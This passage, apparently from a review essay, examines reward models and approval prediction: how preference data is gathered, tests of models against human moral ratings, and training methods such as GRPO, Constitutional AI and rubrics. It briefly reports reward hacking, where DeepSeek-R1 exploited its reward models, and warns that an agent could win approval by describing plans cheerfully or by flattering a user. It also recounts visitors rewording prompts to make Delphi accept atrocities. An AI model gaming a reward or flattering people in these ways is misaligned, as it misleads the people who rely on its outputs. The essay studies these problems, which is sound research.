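More often, developers ask people to judge answers directly. In the interface that Askell and colleagues used in 2021, a worker typed a request, saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. For HelpSteer2, the set of 7,000 comparisons in the WorldPM experiments, trained annotators followed written guidelines to rate answers on five qualities, and several people checked each answer. Unlike forum votes, these judgments are about the kind of text the reward model will have to score.

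Paid comparisons are expensive, and people who know that someone is collecting their opinions may not give their real ones. Li and colleagues give the example of an annotator who recommends a nature documentary for a relaxing evening but would actually watch *Love Island*. Private clicks have less of this bias, but they may reflect enjoyment more than approval.

AI judges are cheaper than human ones. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the set of 100,000 comparisons that Wang and colleagues used. But a model trained on such ratings may learn the judge's preferences instead of people's. In a *WorldPM* experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model to filter their forum data, discarding every pair in which it disagreed with the voters. A model trained on the discarded pairs learned the opposite preferences about as well as other models had learned the usual ones, which would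 be unexpected if those votes were random noise. The researchers concluded that the filter mostly selected for the reward model's own preferences, and that apparent contradictions in the votes reflect real human preferences.

Recent open reward models nevertheless rely on data made for the purpose, often by people and AI systems together. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million comparisons. People carefully checked a small part, and language models extended those judgments to the rest. The team trained on 26 million of the comparisons, more than the total number of forum pairs in WorldPM.

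Most of a reward model's information about people probably comes from ordinary text, but purpose-made comparisons now matter most in training the model to turn that information into a score. Wang and colleagues, who had good reason to favour votes, come close to this view when they write that progress on subjective questions is "less about scaling pre-training data" than about better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences. They add that in mathematics and coding, developers increasingly use mechanical checks and depend less on any model of preference.

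### Cases written to make the model fail

Drexler's idea of inviting the public to "fool the AI" had a trial in October 2021, when Delphi's makers put the model online. Anyone could type in an act and read the verdict. Visitors soon found that they could change the verdict by rewording the question. For example, adding that an act would make everybody happy could lead the model to accept an atrocity.

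This is the kind of weakness Drexler wanted such a challenge to expose. Delphi's makers later had people label some of the visitors' questions and used them to train a revised version, so the whole loop he described took place at least once. But no one had organised the visitors to search for errors, and many were trying to get something outrageous to post, so a collection of such cases over-represents errors that people want to share.

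AI companies organised the search for hard cases better, but they tested assistants rather than models that predict approval. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers and published 38,961 of the attempts. These attempts show where an assistant misbehaves, but they become data about approval only once somebody has judged the answers.

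AI systems now write many of the hard cases used to train reward models. Rosset and colleagues had a language model break a good answer into claims, corrupt each one while keeping it believable, and reassemble the answer. They then trained the preference model to score the original above the corrupted version. Before training, they tested each type of answer pair on people and dropped any type in which people chose the supposedly better answer less than 70% of the time.

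Researchers use similar cases as tests, including the adversarial ones in *WorldPM*. Loss on those tests fell as the number of forum pairs grew, so ordinary votes can teach a model some of what Drexler meant it to learn from hard cases. After training on the votes alone, the largest model caught around 90% of the flawed answers in two of the test sets. But these flaws are errors of fact or relevance. A plan that is accurate and on topic but unacceptable to the neighbours is a different sort of hard case, and the Delphi episode is still the best example of the public supplying such cases.

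Claim 1 is partly met. Models do learn a good deal from the existing record about what people approve of, but developers still rely on comparisons they pay for, and the votes they have added have not consistently improved safety.

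## Testing whether models predict human approval, and whose

Claims 2 and 3 are about how well a model predicts approval, whatever data it learned from. Claim 2 is that its predictions can be broad and good enough to supply common-sense defaults, and claim 3 is that they can cover disagreement between people. Most researchers who have tested these abilities had other purposes, and several wanted to know whether a language model could replace the volunteers in psychology experiments.

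### How such a test works

Researchers write short descriptions of acts and ask people to rate each one, for example from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They give a model the same descriptions without the ratings and record its predictions. Then they measure the error, most simply as the average distance between the prediction and the average human rating:

mean absolute error = (|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + … + |pₙ − hₙ|) / n

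Here p₁ is the prediction for scenario 1, h₁ is the average human rating of that scenario, and n is the number of scenarios.

Many researchers also report R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the predictions account for. A model that rates every act 2 points too high has an R² of 1, because its predictions rise and fall with people's ratings, but its mean absolute error is 2. A service that must reject any plan below a certain level of approval needs a low error as well as a high R².

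Real models can show a milder version of this problem. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from the human average in 52 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

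A test also needs a human baseline, because an error of 0.7 points means little until we know how far a typical person's rating is from the average.

### Everyday norms

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared models with individual people in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviours, such as arguing, belching and praying aloud, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated a random 50 of these scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers report about 40 ratings per scenario, though their other numbers work out to nearer 50.

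In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. The predictions accounted for 89% of the variance in the human averages, and GPT-4.5 came closer to those averages than any of the 555 participants did. In August they repeated the test with three newer models.

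| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when limited to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because people could only answer in whole numbers. GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, but a larger average error than the older GPT-4.5. So it was better at telling which acts people find more appropriate, but worse at predicting the ratings themselves.

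GPT-4.5's largest error was about waving to a friend in one's own room. It predicted an average rating of 3.02, and the actual average was 7.72. The researchers don't explain this error, but the model may have treated the scenario as inappropriate because it is slightly odd, since a friend in the same room hardly needs a wave. The three newer models were all within 1.13 points on this scenario. An error of 4.70 on one scenario adds less than 0.01 to the average error over 555, so a model can have a very low average error and still make a few large errors. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class 5.74 points too low and still did better overall than 98% of the participants.

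Several models shared other errors. All four predicted too much approval for kissing at the movies and too little for mumbling there, which the researchers point out is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four were well below the human average for reading in church, perhaps because people thought of hymn books and the models' predictions didn't reflect that. Across all the scenarios, the models tended to err in the same direction on a given scenario, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A service that used a second company's model to check the first would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent.

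In a safety check, predicting too much approval is usually worse than predicting too little. Six of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors were overestimates of approval, but in all six the human average was between 4.45 and 5.39, near the middle of the scale, so none involved an act that people clearly rejected. This is good evidence for common-sense defaults, at least about manners, but weaker evidence about acts with victims or situations that no one has written much about.

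### People were doing a different task

The comparison with individuals favours the models, because GPT-4.5 had to predict the average rating while each person gave their own view. A man who gives crying on a bus a 9 because he sees nothing wrong with it may still know that other people mind.

The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32. With about 40 ratings per scenario, this implies that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, someone who gives their own opinion will typically be about 1.6 points from the average. That is more than twice GPT-4.5's error, so a model could predict averages only moderately well and still beat most people.

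Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the tasks. They argue that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of a shared standard, not just a personal preference, and suggest that future researchers also ask people to predict the average. Economists already have a method for a similar task. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in Britain how appropriate various ways of splitting £10 were and offered a 50p bonus for matching the most common answer. People paid this way would be a fairer baseline.

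Even so, the ability to predict the average matters, because a service would consult an approval model to estimate how people in general would react. GPT-4.5's predictions here were a better guide to that than any individual's opinion would be.

### When a few words change

The scenarios in that test were familiar, and the design extends a 1974 study, so models may have read earlier ratings of similar scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would still agree with people when the text was less familiar. It built on a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios, which altered the meaning but left most of the text the same.

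They asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| What the person did | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
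| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| *Took a shortcut* / *ran* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed ones. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise according to similar wording rather than similar meaning.

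That conclusion may be too strong for current models. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time, and the researchers did not test the larger systems that did well on everyday norms. They also asked the models for their own ratings, not for predictions of people's average rating. Some of the changed scenarios are bizarre (one involves closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito), and a model might treat a strange word as a typo, although the researchers instructed it not to.

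Still, near-duplicates like these will come up in real work. A software service might propose deleting a customer's old backups, or deleting the customer's only backups. A test made up of familiar cases would not show whether an approval model can tell the two proposals apart.

Models also fail in the opposite way, changing their judgment of an act because of something that has little to do with it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested scenarios in which the narrator expressed feelings with no direct connection to the act. Seven models rated the act more acceptable when the feelings were positive and less acceptable when they were negative. The effect reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts, although more capable models were less susceptible. People's moral judgments also vary with their mood, so this may not all be error. But Schröder and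 colleagues cite earlier work by Garcia and others in which a scenario's framing shifted models' judgments more than people's. If a model is this sensitive to tone, an agent will get higher approval by describing its plans cheerfully than by describing them neutrally.

### Delphi four years on

Delphi, the model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, was meant to handle changes of context. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller evaluation by Delphi's makers. Delphi judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test how well it handled such changes.

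Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of the judgments held back from its training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general training does not give models enough moral sense and that developers need to teach it explicitly.

GPT-3's accuracy rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some worked examples in its prompt. A few examples can't have taught it much about right and wrong, so a good part of its disadvantage probably came from a prompt that hadn't shown what form of answer the test required. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 1,700 judgments, so the underlying model seems to have already learned most of what it needed from ordinary text and from earlier training on common-sense questions. The held-back judgments also came from the same collection as the training data, so the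 92.8% figure measures performance on familiar kinds of cases.

Delphi's makers list cultural insensitivity and pervasive biases among its failures. It also had trouble with acts that might be illegal. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they gave the example of running a red light when in a hurry, which they thought a model should never accept. Drexler's later suggestion that AI systems should consult the law as well as a model of approval would help in such cases.

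### Unfamiliar cases

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that most of these tests check whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. These scenarios state the morally important fact in a sentence or two, but in an agent's real plan that fact might be one line among hundreds.

Whistleblowing is a harder case than minor rudeness, such as belching on a bus, because people often admire the act and distrust the person. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models versions of a story in which a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared the models' ratings with those of two groups of people, of 125 and 742.

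Most of the models reproduced the overall pattern of people's judgments of the doctor's character, but their judgments differed from people's in the motives they gave the doctor. In the smaller group of people, reporting the fraud barely changed ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (by −0.01 points on a six-point scale). In all five models, it raised those ratings, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated the doctor's hostility towards the colleague 0.66 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud, while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes.

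An approval model might be able to judge this doctor without accounting for motives. But if a company's AI service were deciding whether to report an employee's expenses to the tax authorities, a model that treated whistleblowing only as public-spirited would fail to predict the resentment the report could cause.

People may also judge an AI system by a different standard than they judge a person. In the first of two experiments, Niszczota and Antoniou told some participants that a person had split the £10 and others that a language model had split it on a person's behalf. Participants rated the same splits as less appropriate when the language model made them, although the most common answer did not change. In the second experiment, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human, but they did not object more when a machine rejected an offer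 than when a human did.

This matters for Drexler's proposal because the existing record he proposes using consists almost entirely of people judging other people. A model trained on it might wrongly predict that people would accept a stern letter about an unpaid bill from a machine, because they would accept the same letter from a clerk. Developers would need new judgments about AI conduct to correct such errors.

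### Whose approval

Most of these results depend on the opinions of Americans. Delphi's judgments came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and Strimling and colleagues warn that the models might do worse on the norms of culturally distant societies. The evidence from other countries is mixed. Schröder and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4o agreed well with people across various cultural contexts, and another in which models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when researchers told them whom to imitate.

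*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested which US groups the models resemble most. It used 400 rules of thumb from *Social Chemistry 101*, the source of the earlier blender example. For each rule, 50 people from a pool of 100 had estimated how widely others would agree, choosing one of five bands from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers asked 11 models a similar question and counted how many bands each model's answer was from a group's most common answer.

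All 11 models were closest to people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to people earning under $30,000.

This is limited evidence. The pool had only 100 people, so some groups must have been very small, and knowing which group the models matched most closely doesn't tell us how much worse they did for the others. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The layout of the prompt also mattered a great deal. For rules taken from a confessions forum, the smallest Llama model's average error rose from 0.77 bands to 2.56 when the researchers added descriptions of the options. That increase may well be larger than any difference between age groups.

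Telling the model whose approval to predict may do little to solve the problem. Wu and Dreher simulated respondents of different ages, genders and student status, and these differences had little effect on the models' ratings. Their two groups of real people differed in average age by almost 16 years, but an age difference of that size changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. The two groups of people differed by 0.34 points in how far they attributed the doctor's behaviour to duty, whereas no model produced a difference of more than 0.07. Age may not explain the groups' disagreement, because they had also read slightly different versions of the story, but the models did not reproduce it, whatever its cause.

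### Averages and disagreement

Suppose a housing association wants to turn a shared lawn into parking spaces. Half the residents rate the plan 0 and the other half rate it 9, for an average of 4.5. A plan to repaint the bin shed might also average 4.5, because everybody gives it a 4 or a 5. A model that predicts 4.5 for both plans would have no error by the measure in the everyday-norms test, even though only the parking plan would set residents against each other.

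To test claim 3, researchers need to compare the whole spread of predicted ratings with the spread of actual ones. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones. For the parking spaces, the distance is 4.5 points if a model predicts that everyone would give 4.5, and 0 if it predicts an even split between 0 and 9.

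General-purpose models are worse at predicting how people's judgments vary than at predicting the average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected detailed real-life dilemmas along with people's judgments of them. Where people disagreed strongly, the models did not capture the range of views and tended towards the majority opinion. The models' explanations of their judgments also relied on a narrower set of values than people's explanations did. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values narrowed the gap substantially, so models may contain more information about minority views than their default answers show.

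Reward models have a further difficulty, which is built into the usual way of training them. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, the standard method assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the best-fitting score for the blunt answer is about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The result would be the same if every rater chose the blunt answer seven times out of ten. The scores therefore don't show whether a minority consistently prefers the gentle answer, and a system trained to get the highest score will be blunt with everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the common practice of fitting one reward to pooled judgments. It adds that raters can disagree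 because their values differ, not just because they are careless, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

Some researchers have built reward models that predict disagreement directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that produces a spread of possible ratings instead of a single score. In tests on chatbot answers that several people had rated, it was more likely to predict separate clusters of high and low ratings for the answers people disagreed about most. This is close to what Drexler asked for, although the ratings concern the quality of text rather than the acceptability of acts.

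Opinions can also change once people learn what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, showed 2,159 people dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Some participants then saw how the forum's users had divided, but none of their arguments. These participants switched sides or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% among participants who saw nothing about other people's views. So if a service told a client that 40% of the neighbours would probably object to a plan, this could change the opinion it was trying to predict. It could be useful to know which judgments change this easily, but a test with one rating per person can't identify them.

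### Tests of reward models

Developers of reward models test them differently, by checking whether the model picks the right answer from a set. RewardBench 2, a widely cited benchmark of this kind, contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Except in one category, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the good answer the highest score. Random choice would be right 25% of the time.

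Five of the categories are factual accuracy, mathematics, staying on topic, safety, and following precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". The sixth, called Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers. For example, if the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores.

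Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. The best, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%. It chose correctly on 96.7% of the safety prompts but only 66.3% of those with precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge, scored 79.5%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than they had on the original RewardBench.

Most of these categories have little to do with approval. The researchers used programs, majority votes among generated solutions, AI judges and manual checks to decide which answers were right. They favored questions of accuracy over human preferences, which they consider subjective. The safety category is the most relevant, since it tests whether an assistant should comply with a request or refuse. But the researchers were deliberately cautious in areas of safety where users might disagree. A high score is therefore almost no evidence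 for or against claim 3.

Later researchers have used the benchmark even more narrowly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asked AI judges to choose the best of the four answers and left out Ties, which did not fit this format.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, uses pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in whether they suit a particular user's needs. The best current reward models had significant difficulty with it. This agrees with WorldPM's flat results on subjective tests and suggests that reward models have learned much more about general quality than about what particular users want.

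Picking the better answer is a narrower skill than judging an action, partly because it requires only a relative judgment. Adding 10 to both scores in the formula above doesn't change the result, so a reward model can learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is acceptable. Given four brutal plans for clearing a homeless camp, it would still rank one highest. An approval model that checks actions needs a threshold below which the service should stop, and comparisons alone don't provide one.

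The other difficulty is that judging an action takes more information than judging an answer, because an action has consequences beyond the text. A reward model needs only the question and the reply to judge whether a reply about drain cleaner is correct and polite. But whether people would approve of pouring drain cleaner down a particular sink depends on the pipes, the river and who lives downstream. Even a model that can judge such a case correctly when asked may still flatter a user who poured the cleaner down the sink.

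Claim 2 is partly met. Models predict the average view of familiar conduct well, but they can go wrong when a small change in wording changes the meaning. Claim 3 is also partly met, but to a lesser extent. Methods for predicting disagreement exist, but general models still tend to predict the majority view, and the usual reward model reduces disagreement to a single score.

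## Using predicted approval to train a system: reward models and AI-feedback critics

Developers mostly use predicted approval to train other models, which Drexler mentioned only in a footnote. He expected predicted approval to serve as a prior, both for whoever defines a system's objectives and for a system that has to generalise from a few specific approvals (claim 4). He also expected approval models to arrive before advanced agents, and thought they need not be agents themselves (claim 7). How well these claims fit current practice depends on how the training works.

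### From pairs of answers to a score

A tenant might ask a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler and get two drafts. One gives the date the boiler failed and asks for a repair, and the other threatens to sue. A rater prefers the first, and the developer collects many thousands of choices like this one. Raters can also rank longer lists, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

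To build the reward model, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that gives a single number. That number is the answer's score, r. Most developers turn scores into predictions with the formula described earlier, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Written with a single exponential, it shows that only the gap between the two scores matters:

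P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1.0, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

Early in training the scores are little better than random. Training improves them by lowering a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln P(the answer the rater chose)

The rater chose A, so the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss would have been 1.31. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. The adjustment is larger when the model predicted the rater's choice poorly, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

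The model has to infer why the rater disliked version B, using the pattern of choices and what it learned about threats and landlords during pretraining.

### Training a model on the score

The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) explains that developers never observe the true quality of an answer. They can only obtain a limited number of noisy judgments, which are the main cost of training when they come from people. A reward model can supply millions of judgments cheaply.

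In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to maximise

average score − β × drift

Drift is the distance between the model in training and a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. Researchers measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(probability now / probability under the reference model) over the answers the model now writes. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), researchers working on a model that answers questions about images made two copies of a starting model, then trained one and froze the other as the reference.

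If an answer has become 20 times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 3, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 points off the answer's score. The penalty keeps the model's language natural and its answers similar to the ones the reward model learned from, where the scores are most reliable. Some developers use a very weak penalty. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to judge answers, the weight was 0.001, so the same answer would lose only 0.003 points.

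A common way to carry out the training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the scores of the rest. *KV-Skill* (2026) gives the usual formula:

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four messages to the landlord score 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.6, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.55, so the messages' advantages are about −1.5, −0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Training makes the last two messages more likely and the first two less likely.

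Like the comparisons, these advantages depend only on differences in score, so if all four messages contained threats, training would still make the mildest threats more likely.

The same procedure works with a verifiable reward, which doesn't require predicting approval. If one of four solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, it scores 1 and the others score 0, which gives advantages of about 1.7 and −0.6. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Developers like such rewards because they are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they can't use a mechanical check to determine whether a message to a landlord is tactful.

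### Written principles in place of raters

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human judgments about harm with those of a language model. They started with an assistant that they had trained on human feedback to be helpful and that would comply with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the assistant criticised and revised its own answers. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the assistant to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It responded that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against breaking in. The researchers repeated this cycle several times with different principles, then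 trained a model to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model read them along with a principle and chose the better one. The researchers used the probability it gave each choice as the reward model's training target. If it gave answer A 80%, the target for P(A preferred to B) was 0.8 instead of 1, which the reward model would match by scoring A about 1.4 higher than B. The researchers mixed these comparisons with human ones about helpfulness, trained the reward model on both, and used it in reinforcement learning as before. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm.

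One of the principles was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Applying it takes knowledge from pretraining, much as Drexler proposed, but it concerns an imaginary good person, while he wanted predictions of how real people would react. The researchers said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

AI feedback no longer requires a reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to use AI feedback. A language model can label comparisons for training a reward model, or it can supply the reward directly during reinforcement learning.

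Critique and revision have also changed, because researchers now train the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to reward it. The simplest scores the critique alone, for example on whether it is specific and faithful to the answer. The second ignores the critique and uses a judge's score for the revised answer: 1 if it is better than the original, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. In the third, a judge sees the critique and both answers, and assesses whether the critique found a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

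The second of these rewards can credit a critique for an improvement it did not cause. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking a model to try again could explain gains that others had attributed to critique. Rewarding the critique alone, however, can reward well-written advice that does not help.

### Reward models that reason in text

The reward model in the boiler example gives a number without an explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment, then gives a score or picks the better answer. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compared both kinds on five benchmarks that test whether a model picks the better of two answers.

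| Model | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large general model used as a judge | 86.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Single score | 76.5 |
| Mix-GRM | Generative | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | Generative | 65.2 |

Writing out an assessment did not by itself make a small model a better judge. Skywork-Reward-8B, which gives only a number, did slightly better than the researchers' own generative model and far better than DeepSeek's. The best judge was a large general-purpose model, which suggests that broad ability matters more here than the form of the output. This lends some support to Drexler's view that a model of approval can draw on general knowledge, though these benchmarks test how well models judge the quality of answers.

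During training, a generative reward model can pick the better of two answers half the time by luck, so a correct choice does not show that its reasons were good. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore uses GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to measure how closely the reward model's critiques agree with human-written ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses scores from other AI systems as the standard instead. Several leading models score each answer on each criterion, and the median becomes the target for a smaller reward model. Training rewards the smaller model for matching the target scores and for producing machine-readable output, but does not supervise its written reasoning. The resulting model predicts how other AI systems would score an answer, and it predicts human approval only to the extent that their scores do.

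### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a language model checks each criterion and the developer combines the results into one score. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, but the training then depends heavily on how well the language model judges the answers.

Developers can have a model write a new rubric for each prompt. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric generator trained on human preferences between long research reports. For each question, the generator writes weighted criteria, a judge scores the candidate reports against them, and each report's weighted total is its reward.

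A rubric for the boiler message might give 3 points for saying what failed and when, 1 for requesting a repair date and 2 for requesting a temporary heater. Suppose three of four messages meet only the first two criteria and score 4 out of 6, while the fourth meets only the third and scores 2. The fourth message's advantage is −1.7, and each of the others has an advantage of 0.6. Training therefore discourages the only message that requests a heater, including the request itself.

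*Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* calls these "suppressed criteria" and reports that they affected over 57% of training samples, with an average of 1.8 per sample. This matters for an approval model because the rare criterion may be the one that protects somebody. A rubric can record several concerns, but adding them up loses much of that information. The researchers propose a method that keeps a separate learning signal for individual criteria.

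### Models that grade themselves

Many developers now use the same model to write answers and to judge them. *AudioRSI* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, from work on models that answer questions about recordings. The model writes several lines of reasoning, and a copy of it compares each one with all the others. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the average becomes the self-critique reward:

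total reward = reward for a correct answer + α × self-critique reward

The self-critique reward helps when the verifiable reward cannot separate the candidates. If four lines of reasoning all reach the right answer and the model ranks them without ties, they receive self-critique rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so training can still favour the one ranked highest. The researchers also argue that using a copy of the model as the critic keeps the critic's standard close to what the model can do.

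However, learning to solve problems does not automatically teach a model to spot its own mistakes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved mathematics problems and judged each of its own steps. When the researchers rewarded only the answers and their format, it detected at most 31.6% of faulty steps. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised this to 57.3%, according to GPT-5-mini, whose judgments matched verifiable results about 90% of the time on a subset. Training can therefore greatly improve a model's grading of its own work, but this model still missed over two-fifths of its errors in a subject where errors are relatively easy to define.

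### What the laboratories report using

The developers that publish the most detail about training are Chinese companies that release their models' parameters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's, and the company published *DeepSeek-V4* in 2026. *Kimi K2* (July 2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describe Moonshot AI's Kimi models.

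| Model | Reward when a program can check the result | Reward for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | Rules | A reward model with a single score, trained on human preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Rules for accuracy and format | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Mechanical checks, such as unit tests for code | The model compares its own answers using rubrics |
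| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Task success | Generative reward models that judge qualities such as helpfulness |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules and test cases | The model judges its own work using rubrics |

All five combine predicted quality with verifiable rewards, but the companies do not say what share of training depends on each. The best indication comes from DeepSeek-R1. Its first round of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards. The last round had 1,700 steps, and the developers used reward models for helpfulness and safety in only the final 400 steps because they found that longer use led DeepSeek-R1 to exploit them. Qwen3 went through a reasoning stage on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, then a general stage covering more than 20 kinds of task.

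DeepSeek had stopped using single-score reward models by the time of *DeepSeek-V4*. It trains one model both to answer hard-to-verify tasks and to judge the answers by rubrics, so the two abilities develop together. The company says this needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" because the model can use its own reasoning to generalise from them.

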